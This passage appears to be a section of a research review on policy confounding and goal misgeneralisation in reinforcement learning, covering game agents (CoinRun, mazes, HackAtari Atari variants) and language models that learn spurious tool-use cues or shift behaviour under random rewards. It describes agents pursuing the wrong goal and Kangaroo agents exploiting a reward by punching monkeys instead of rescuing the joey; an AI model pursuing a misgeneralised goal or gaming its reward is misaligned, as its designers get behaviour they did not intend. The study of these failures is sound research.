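Suau and colleagues designed their grids to expose the problem and did not establish how often it occurs elsewhere. Several studies of larger systems have found failures that look similar, though none was designed to test for policy confounding.

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 learners to control simulated walking robots, then had each one take over in the middle of another learner's successful run. On a humanoid robot, PPO learners failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% when they took over from other PPO learners. Replay buffers did not reliably prevent the problem. When learners using two off-policy algorithms took over from others trained by the same method, SAC's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0% and TD3's from 0.6% to 60.5%. The increase also depended on the task. On a four-legged robot that seldom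 falls over, PPO's failure rate rose only from 1.0% to 3.5%.

Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which a learner uses its habitual posture as a cue for what to do next. A simpler explanation is that different learners visited hardly any of the same states, so each was taking over in positions it had never practised. A network can fail in such positions without having learned any false connection. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing one variable at a time, which Lan and colleagues did not do. Their remedy fits both explanations. Restarting some training episodes from states the learner had visited earlier cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third in most settings.

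*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, though also a small one. A learner starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. A learner that goes straight to the centre sees each colour in only one position, so the colour perfectly predicts the right move. The researchers chose the colours, but the correlation depends on the learner taking the direct route. If it also visited the other arms, it would see every colour in every position, and colour would no longer predict the move. Over 100 runs, PPO solved all four training versions but did not carry the skill over to a white background.

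Outside a simulation, a crash at more than 80 kilometres an hour often destroys a racing drone, so relying on a narrow routine is risky. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, found that policies trained on a single track in effect memorise one trajectory. In one test, they added a gate along the path that the drone already flew, and the drone crashed even though the correct route was the same. The new gate did change the drone's readings of where the next gates were, so the crash could reflect a habit tied to those readings or simple unfamiliarity with them. Policies trained on one track completed none of the unseen tracks, compared with 69.8% for a policy trained on a changing set of tracks. That policy was about 15% slower than the single-track policies on the tracks they were trained on.

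## Game-playing agents tested after one feature is changed

The extra gate in the drone test changed several of the drone's readings at once. In a video game, researchers can often move, recolour or remove one thing without changing anything else. Some have built a cue into the training levels and then broken its link with the reward. Others have checked whether agents trained on ordinary games rely on cues that nobody planted.

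### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on automatically generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

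An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The trained agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it was estimated to, so they had not learned to ignore it completely. They missed it even less often when some of the training levels had the coin somewhere other than the end.

Agents that run to the end could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers let the player pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept going right.

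The critic, the part of the network that predicts the return, had learned to associate reward with the wall at the end of a level, while the policy had learned to move right. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When an agent ran through the open wall, the prediction was highest just before the wall.

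Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases, meaning that the policy and the critic tend towards different solutions when several fit the training data. The two are also trained for different tasks. Going right was the correct move almost everywhere in training, and the episode ended at the coin, so the policy never had to learn to stop. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come, and the wall is a good sign that it is close. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

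The same researchers found similar behaviour in mazes. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when tested with the cheese somewhere else. It also favoured the corner when training had placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, unless that region was quite large. As in the two-weight illustration, the mouse came to rely on a cue, here the corner, that predicted the reward imperfectly.

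In a third game, the player used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. The agent failed to account for the number of chests left, which was relevant, because in training that number had never made a key worthless.

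Langosco and colleagues also applied their formal test for goal misgeneralisation to example paths in a small grid. The test compares how well a goal-pursuing agent and an unoptimised device explain a path. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path leading to where the goal used to be came from a goal-pursuing agent, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The calculation is feasible in a small grid because there are few possible goals, but it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

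### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of their mazes, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. It seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fits "yellow things" as well as "lines".

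Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked into why this happened. They first found that the game made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time, when it shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. They redrew both objects in pure colours, fixed the maze at five squares by five and removed the dead ends. A training run now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

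Their explanation is based on the network receiving each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid, while a yellow gem is bright. An agent that uses the green grid should therefore go to the gem, as if it preferred colour to shape. When the same agent must choose between a green line and a yellow gem, both are visible in that grid, and it may go to the line, as if it preferred shape to colour.

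The results mostly fit this. Of 100 agents trained on the original textured backgrounds, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike, which suggests that the textures had made one grid more useful than the other. Given a choice between a green line and a red line, the agents split roughly evenly and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some had divided the credit between two inputs that always matched.

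The colour grids only partly explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones explained 56% of the variation in how much it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, less than the researchers expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

The agents in each set of 100 differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Changing the seed was enough to turn an apparent preference for colour into one for shape. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single primary colour. An experiment with three training runs would have had about a 0.6% chance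 of producing an agent like the first. A few runs can show that training may produce reliance on a given cue, but they give little evidence of how often it does or what else it might produce.

### Coloured doors and a clock

Many game-playing networks first reduce the image to a short list of features and then choose an action from those features. After a change, the features may no longer contain what the task requires, or they may contain it while the second step uses them badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to tell which has happened. They compare three agents in the changed environment: the original, a version with only the decision step retrained there, and an agent trained there from scratch. If V is the return each of them earns, then

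decision regret = V(decision step retrained) − V(original)

recognition regret = V(trained from scratch) − V(decision step retrained).

The researchers tested this in small mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a dividing wall. The door could be at the north end, the centre or the south end. In training, north doors and their keys were always red, central ones green and southern ones blue, so the colour alone was enough to choose a route. In the test, all doors and keys were grey. One agent trained on the coloured mazes without further changes. A second trained on mazes with added false doors of the same colour as the real one, so that only the colour showed where the real door was. A third trained with grey keys and doors from the start. The table gives the results on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1.

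| What the agent saw | Loss in training | Loss in test | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door positions and colours | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Colours, with false doors | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Door positions only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first two agents failed about equally badly, but for different reasons. The second agent, the one with the false doors, had learned features that contained little except the colour, so retraining its decision step didn't help much. Hüyük and colleagues call such features under-specific. The first agent's features, which they call over-specific, usually still contained the door's position, but they also contained its colour, so a grey door produced features that were new to the decision step. The balance between these two causes varied a lot between training runs, especially for the first agent.

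High decision regret doesn't show whether the first agent had been following the colour. The agent could have kept the door's position among its features and still chosen its route by colour, and retraining the decision step would have fixed that too. Unlike a grey door, a red door at the south end could show whether the agent followed the colour, because an agent that did would go north.

Shortening the first agent's feature list below the original 64 numbers did not improve its total loss. Its decision regret fell, but its recognition regret rose, and the network tended to keep the colour when it had to leave something out.

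Hüyük and colleagues also added a cue to the Atari game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. They made the game fully predictable, ended each episode at the first point and put a bar at the top of the screen that showed how much time had passed. An agent that could see only the bar played almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.023 on the same scale, because it had in effect learned when to make each move. When the researchers delayed the start of play without advancing the bar, the agent's loss rose to 0.954.

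A more ordinary agent could see the game, the bar and decorative images beside the game. Its loss after a delayed start was 0.655. An agent with the same view except for the bar had a loss of 0.001. Both faced the same unfamiliar starts, so the visible bar must have caused the difference.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so an agent can closely estimate the ball's height from the height of that paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the correlation between the two heights at over 99%. They discovered it by accident while building agents whose decisions people could read. These agents receive a list of objects and the relations between them, and the researchers convert the trained policy into a decision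 tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree for Pong showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Researchers tested the agents in a version of the game where the opponent still played but was invisible. Both the readable agents and standard agents trained on pixels dropped to about the level of random play. The standard agents often failed even to reach the ball, which was still visible.

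Importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting such networks, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For the standard agents, they had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing sensibly. But an importance map shows only that an object matters, not what the network uses it for. An agent might use the position of the opponent's paddle to aim where the opponent can't reach, or to find the ball.

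The opponent's paddle has a legitimate use in Pong, but it is irrelevant to where the ball will arrive. An agent can also win without it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their readable agent learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent by hitting steep shots that were hard to return. They suggest that agents come to rely on the paddle because it is a more reliable cue than the ball, which flickers on the screen. That would also let training assign credit to the paddle faster.

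### Atari games made easier

The discovery in Pong led to a wider search, for which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 changes to 33 Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs. In Pong, it can hold the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The *JAXtari* project (2026) rebuilds the games in code that researchers can edit directly, which makes such tests easier to set up.

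Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. Earlier studies had mostly made games harder, and an agent that does worse on a harder game may have learned the right skills but not well enough. Difficulty can't explain why an agent does worse on an easier game.

The researchers tested agents on the changed games without further training. The agents had been trained on the original games with six standard algorithms, mostly for 200 million frames. To check that the changes were easy, the researchers also recruited people online, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a changed version for 15. The paper mostly gives 128 participants, after exclusions from the 160 who finished, but gives 134 in one passage. Both figures amount to about eight or nine people per game.

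People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where two banks became police cars, and more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The agents did much worse. IMPALA, which combines a larger network with training spread over many machines, was the most robust of the six, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. The table shows average scores before and after some of the changes.

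| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
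| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The study shows that most of these changes don't trouble people, but it is weaker evidence of how much better people adapt than the agents do. The people tested were beginners, and many played poorly. They lost heavily at both versions of Pong, and PPO after its collapse did about as well as they did on the original game. Their gains in Pong, Breakout and Boxing are within the margin of error. They always played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

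The figure of 10 games also depends on how one measures a drop. The paper first subtracts random play's score. IMPALA's score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62 after the change, but random play scored more than IMPALA in both versions and improved by more. The paper's formula therefore gives a 57% drop, and the count reaches 10 only if Bowling is included.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected most of these agents. In Boxing, one that saw only the outlines of objects scored 96 whichever colour the player was. Changes to how a game works had more effect. The readable agents held up best, with performance dropping by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but the others often failed.

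In Pong, the effect of a motionless opponent depended heavily on the form of the agent's input. All the object-based agents used PPO. One received each kind of object on a separate image layer, and its score fell from 19 to 17 when the opponent was motionless. Another received a list of object positions and classes, and its score fell from 19 to −20, worse than the agent that received pixels. Perhaps a list makes the cue easier to use because it gives the height of the opponent's paddle as a single number.

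### Reliance, unfamiliarity and missing points

Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. When agents do worse on an easier version of a game, added difficulty can't be the cause, but other explanations remain possible.

One possible explanation is that the change removed the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than reaching it. The 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues describes how agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without the monkeys, such an agent scores zero. The fault was in the reward. The agent had not mistaken an irrelevant variable for a relevant one, since punching monkeys did earn points. Something similar may have happened in Seaquest, where the change removed the enemies, and in River Raid, where it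 restricted shooting. Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid are among the games in which IMPALA lost more than half its performance.

Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out as the cause of a change in behaviour. Some irrelevant variables, such as the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong, change during training and correlate with the right action. Others never change, such as the colour of the ball in Breakout, so the agent can't use them to decide which way to move. But nothing in training teaches the network that a ball of another colour is still a ball. Changing either kind of variable changes what the agent does, so both count as reliance by the counterfactual test, although the agent has learned to use one thing as a stand-in for another only in the first case.

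A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), shows that unfamiliarity can have a large effect. The researchers shifted the whole picture slightly by trimming its empty border, which kept every object on the screen and in the same position relative to the others. A PPO agent trained on pixels lost 88% of its performance. Agents given the objects' screen coordinates lost 44% or 50%, depending on the type of network. Agents given positions relative to the player lost 5% or less, as expected, because the shift doesn't change those positions.

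On HackAtari changes, however, the same kind of pixel agent lost only 7% of its performance. Derstroff and colleagues used 10 games and their own measure, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, it means the size of the drop depends heavily on which changes researchers choose, and the collapses in the 2025 study may not be typical of small changes.

Some of the 2025 results look more like the effect of unfamiliarity than of a missing cue. In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, though this change doesn't obviously remove any cue. Freeway had two versions with stationary cars. PPO scored 39 when the cars stood at the edge and 8 in the other version, while IMPALA scored 11 and 35 respectively. If both agents had been using the cars' movement as a cue, both should have failed in both versions.

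An agent's mistakes can help show whether it fails because the changed game is unfamiliar or because it relied on a cue. Reliance on a cue predicts a specific mistake, while unfamiliarity alone does not. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level, and the agents in the colour study went to the object that was visible in their colour grid. In Pong, an agent that finds the ball by looking at the opponent should move its paddle to the same height as the motionless opponent, but a drop in score can't show whether it does.

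Another way is to train a second agent without access to the cue and give both agents the same test, as with the time bar in Pong and the eight extra inputs in CartPole. This works only if the test is also new to the second agent. The readable agent that couldn't see its opponent passed the test with the invisible opponent, but the test changed nothing for that agent. Its success shows that an agent can play without seeing the opponent's paddle, but doesn't show that the other agents failed because they relied on it. The decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles, is better evidence of that reliance, though it directly describes only the readable agent that could see its opponent.

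A third option is to compare changes of similar size to different parts of the screen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in Breakout that recolours either the bricks or the score display and the wall above them, changing about the same number of pixels each time. In a rougher comparison in HackAtari, turning all the bricks red left PPO's score about the same, at 413 instead of 391, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4. PPO can therefore handle some new colouring but depends on the paddle and ball looking the way they did in training, though this doesn't make their colour a stand-in for anything else.

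If people can read a policy, they may be able to predict its failure before running a test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policy was a small decision tree that checked squares near the agent. These checks were enough to solve that grid but had little to do with finding the goal in general. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Under Langosco and colleagues' distinction, this looks more like lost skill than competent pursuit of a wrong goal, even though the cause was again a layout that had never changed.

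## Controlled experiments with language models

A game-playing agent usually starts reinforcement learning with random weights, but a language model has already been trained to predict an enormous amount of text. A word in a question may therefore make the model favour a certain tool or style of answer before it receives any reward. This makes a planted cue harder to interpret than a coloured door in a maze, because two cues that are equally irrelevant to the task can have very different effects.

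### Tags that trigger a web search

In the *Spurious Tool Use* experiment, a tag reading REFERENCE led a language model to search the web while solving school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues trained the model, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code can help. Training lasted 30 GRPO updates, each using 64 questions with eight answers per question, so the model saw each question about twice and produced about 15,000 answers. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

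In each run, the researchers added one tag to every factual question and none of the mathematics problems. Besides the reference tag, they tried a label that looked like a record number from a web index, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The table shows how much each tag raised the rate of web searches on mathematics problems after training.

| Tag | Test problems | Searches with tag | Searches without tag | Rise in points | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without tag |
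|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | School (GSM8K) | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web index | Harder (DeepMath) | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Reference | School | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference | Harder | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer | School | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Answer | Harder | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 48.8% | 57.4% |

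When the model had trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time changed its search rate by −0.3 to +1.8 points. The large rises therefore come from training with the tags.

Accuracy again tracked reliance poorly. The web-index tag caused the most needless searching on school problems, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The answer tag caused a quarter as much needless searching on the same problems, but accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Searching can't account for all of that fall, because accuracy would have dropped by only 9.5 points even if every search had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

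The answer tag probably did harm in another way, because it is an instruction about how to write the answer. On the harder problems, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the untrained model and by 5.2 points in the model trained without tags. On school problems, it lowered their accuracy by a point or less, so training with the tag must have added to the harm there, unless that run's result was due to chance.

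### Why the Python tool was different

The researchers also tried the reverse, putting tags associated with programming on the mathematics problems during training and then testing whether those tags made the model run Python on factual questions. The tags were the word CODE, the header of a cell in a Python notebook, and the line that opens a Python script on Unix systems.

These tags had little effect. The notebook header lowered Python use by 0.3 points on both factual test sets, and the CODE tag raised it by 0.7 and 3.8 points. The script line raised it by 5.2 and 4.6 points, but the same line raised Python use by 4.1 and 5.3 points in a model trained without tags. So the script line prompted Python use on its own, and training with it added almost nothing.

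Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool reliably, and they warn that more capable models may be more vulnerable.

Shared credit would produce the same pattern. When the model answers a factual question eight times, the answers that used a search are more often right, so they tend to have positive advantages. The update then makes searching more likely in that context, which includes the tag. If running Python doesn't make answers to the mathematics problems more likely to be right, it gets no such credit, so a tag on those problems has none to share.

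On this account, the model's reliance on the tags depends on how much it learns while they are present, not on how competent it ends up. In the earlier illustration with two weights, a cue gained less weight when the policy was already fairly competent, so a model that could search well before the tags appeared might rely on them less. The experiment didn't test this because the tags were present while the model was learning to search. A direct test would train several copies of the model to different levels of search skill before adding the tags.

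### What the tag means to the model

The programming tags might also have failed because they were weaker cues. Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the two kinds of tag. When they put the search-related tags on mathematics problems during training, the tags changed Python use on factual questions by between −1.2 and +2.2 points. Better-chosen tags were therefore not enough to create reliance on the tool that the model had failed to learn.

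When they put the programming tags on factual questions instead, the model did learn to search, but the tags raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. That increase came from the notebook header on the harder problems. The same header lowered searching by 2.2 points in a model trained without tags, so the full effect of training with tags was 5.7 points, still much smaller than most of the rises in the table.

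Correlation alone doesn't predict this result, because the CODE tag accompanied factual questions just as consistently as the reference tag did and was just as irrelevant to whether a mathematics problem needed a search. A likely explanation is that words like "reference" appeared near citations and sources in the pretraining data, which made it easier for the update to connect them with searching. In the two-weight illustration, this would correspond to pretraining making one cue stronger than the other.

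Before training, the model hardly ever searched on mathematics problems, whatever their tag, so an engineer testing the tags then would have found no sign that one was riskier than another.

### How reliable a tag has to be

In further runs, Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of factual questions among the training questions that carried the answer tag. The rest were mathematics problems. Needless searching rose substantially when the proportion was 80% or more but hardly at all when it was 70% or less, and they suggest that there may be a threshold.

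The results can show a threshold even if what the model learned has none. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a cue's weight in a linear classifier initially grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is how often the cue is right. The last column assumes that the tag's effect on the logit of searching follows the same rule, with its size taken from the run at 100%. It applies this effect to the harder problems, starting from each run's own search rate without the tag.

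| Tagged questions that were factual | Rise on school problems | Rise on harder problems | Rise on harder problems if the effect is smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The smooth rule also gives a steep fall between 80% and 70%. When a model searches on fewer than one problem in 100, a moderate increase in the odds of searching produces very few extra searches. The runs at 70% and 60% started with especially low search rates, which may have hidden some reliance. This calculation is only an illustration, and it fits the school problems less well because the rise there barely changed between 100% and 80%. But it means 70% shouldn't be considered safe, particularly as the researchers varied the correlation for only one tag.

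### Charging for needless calls

The ordinary reward did not discourage harmless searches, so Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and the call and judged whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. A correct answer then earned 0.5 after one unnecessary search, and after two it earned no more than a wrong answer with none.

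With this penalty, no tag raised searching on mathematics problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged school problems was between 91.8% and 92.8%, slightly higher than in the models trained without tags.

It is not obvious why this worked so well, because the training set contained no mathematics problems with these tags, which is the combination the researchers later tested. The penalty did apply to needless searches on untagged mathematics problems. It could also apply to searches on tagged factual questions that the judge thought the model could answer from memory, which would help break the correlation between the tag and the need to search. The experiment doesn't show which of these cases mattered more.

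The comparison also omits a simpler remedy, a fixed penalty for every tool call, which might have suppressed searching on mathematics just as well. The published accuracy figures for the judge-based penalty cover only mathematics, but it would be most likely to do harm on factual questions, where an error by the judge could discourage a search that the model needed.

### What single runs can support

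Each condition in the study had only one training run. The basic effect is fairly secure, since three different tags produced it on two sets of problems and the runs without tags did not. The finer comparisons are less secure. The reference tag had half the effect of the web-index tag, but the difference could be due to its wording or to the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of maze players that differed only in their seeds, and some players came to prefer opposite features.

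Thirty updates is also a short run. In the two-weight illustration, a cue loses influence as training continues unless it is always right. Longer training could therefore reduce the reliance found at 80% and 90% without affecting the reliance at 100%. It could also give the model time to learn the Python tool, and the programming tags might then start to have an effect.

### Equal credit for every token

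A model's own words can gain credit in the same way as a tag, because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, or a phrase unrelated to the problem, the update reinforces it along with the steps that led to the solution.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, studied tokens to which the model assigns very low probability but that sampling occasionally produces. In one correct answer to a geometry problem about a triangle, the model wrote broken formulas, the word "Daisy" and some Korean text partway through, then restated the problem and solved it. The answer had an advantage of 2.65, the square root of 7. GRPO gives this value to the only correct answer in a group of eight, and it is the highest any answer in such a group can get. An accidental phrase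 therefore gets the most credit when it appears in a rare success.

Tokens that receive equal credit can also change by different amounts. When a policy has a separate logit for each possible next token, the update raises the chosen token's logit in proportion to the advantage multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. That factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 95% and 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.1%, so the rarer token's logit moves about 20 times as far each time it is chosen, though the model samples it far less often.

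To see how common such tokens were, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers with positive advantages. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at different points in the first 50 updates, so errors kept receiving credit throughout this period. The counts don't show that reward made the errors more common, because the same tokens also appear in wrong answers, where they receive blame. If a stray phrase is equally common in both, the credit and blame should cancel over many answers, as chance correlations in a small batch do.

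### Reducing the credit for unlikely tokens

The remedy that Lou and colleagues propose reduces the credit for tokens that are much less likely than the model would expect at that point. It flags a token if

p < α × e^(−H),

where α is 0.01 and H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model is almost certain, the method flags any token with a probability below 1%. If the model is equally undecided between 20 tokens, it flags only those below 0.05%, since an unusual choice is less likely to be a mistake when many continuations are reasonable. A flagged token gets less credit the further it lies below the line. One that is ten times rarer than the line keeps 19% of its credit, and no token keeps less than 10%. The blame for wrong answers stays the same.

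Lou and colleagues trained four models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and two of science questions. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, based on three training runs for each model and method.

On the smallest model, the choice of tokens mattered. The full method averaged 31.7%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary GRPO. When the researchers reduced credit by the same amounts for the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the average fell to 27.0%. Removing all credit from the flagged tokens gave 29.1%, so some of the unlikely tokens were apparently worth learning. The method also did worse early in training when α was 0.1, which flags many more tokens.

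These scores are only indirect evidence that the stray tokens did harm, because reducing credit for rare tokens also makes training steadier in general. In runs twice the usual length, ordinary GRPO levelled off and then declined on one set of competition problems, while the new method kept improving. Part of the benefit could come from avoiding sudden large changes to the policy, whether or not the tokens that caused them were errors.

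Rarity is only a stand-in for irrelevance, and a confident model can write irrelevant text too. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) examined another possible signal by measuring how much each token's probability changes when the model is told that the answer was right. Mostly, the same tokens changed in the same direction when the model was told that the answer was wrong, so the changes were little help in identifying which tokens had led to success. The largest changes were in interchangeable wording rather than problem-specific reasoning. Giving less credit to those sensitive tokens again beat ordinary GRPO.

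### Rewards decided by a coin flip

A random reward has no lasting connection with any feature of the question or the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a particular wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

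The coin-flip result is surprising because the expected gradient is zero. Every answer's advantage averages zero, so increases and decreases in its probability should balance across many runs, though chance can still move the policy in any single run.

Most of the other models that Shao and colleagues trained this way, including models from the Llama and OLMo families, improved little or got worse. The researchers therefore looked at how the Qwen mathematics model behaved before training. They found that 65% of its answers contained Python code. It had no means of running the code, so it wrote the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of the model's answers contained code.

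If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the improvement. An intervention supports the idea that style matters. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer by proposing to use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Shao and colleagues also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the Qwen model's score considerably, so its starting level depended on things unrelated to mathematics.

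### Whether clipping is responsible

Shao and colleagues attribute the model's shift towards writing more code to clipping, a safeguard in both PPO and GRPO. These algorithms often make several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%.

Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often until it reaches one of these limits. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so the average push is downward. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. Shao and colleagues argue that the model therefore shifts towards whatever it already tended to do. When they switched clipping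 off, random rewards did not reliably improve the model, though results varied widely between runs and some runs did improve.

In a reply, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same Qwen model. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, have no clipping and follow the true policy gradient closely. With these two, the model's accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose under correct ones. PPO and GRPO both changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

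They also tried a problem without language, a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea that GRPO favours behaviour that is already likely. However, the mixed results across seeds make it doubtful that random rewards reliably improve even this one model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on one way to reconcile the two groups' results, which is that clipping caused the drift and the direction of the change in accuracy depended partly on luck. Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the training with nearly the same settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often rose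 without clipping and sometimes fell with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported.

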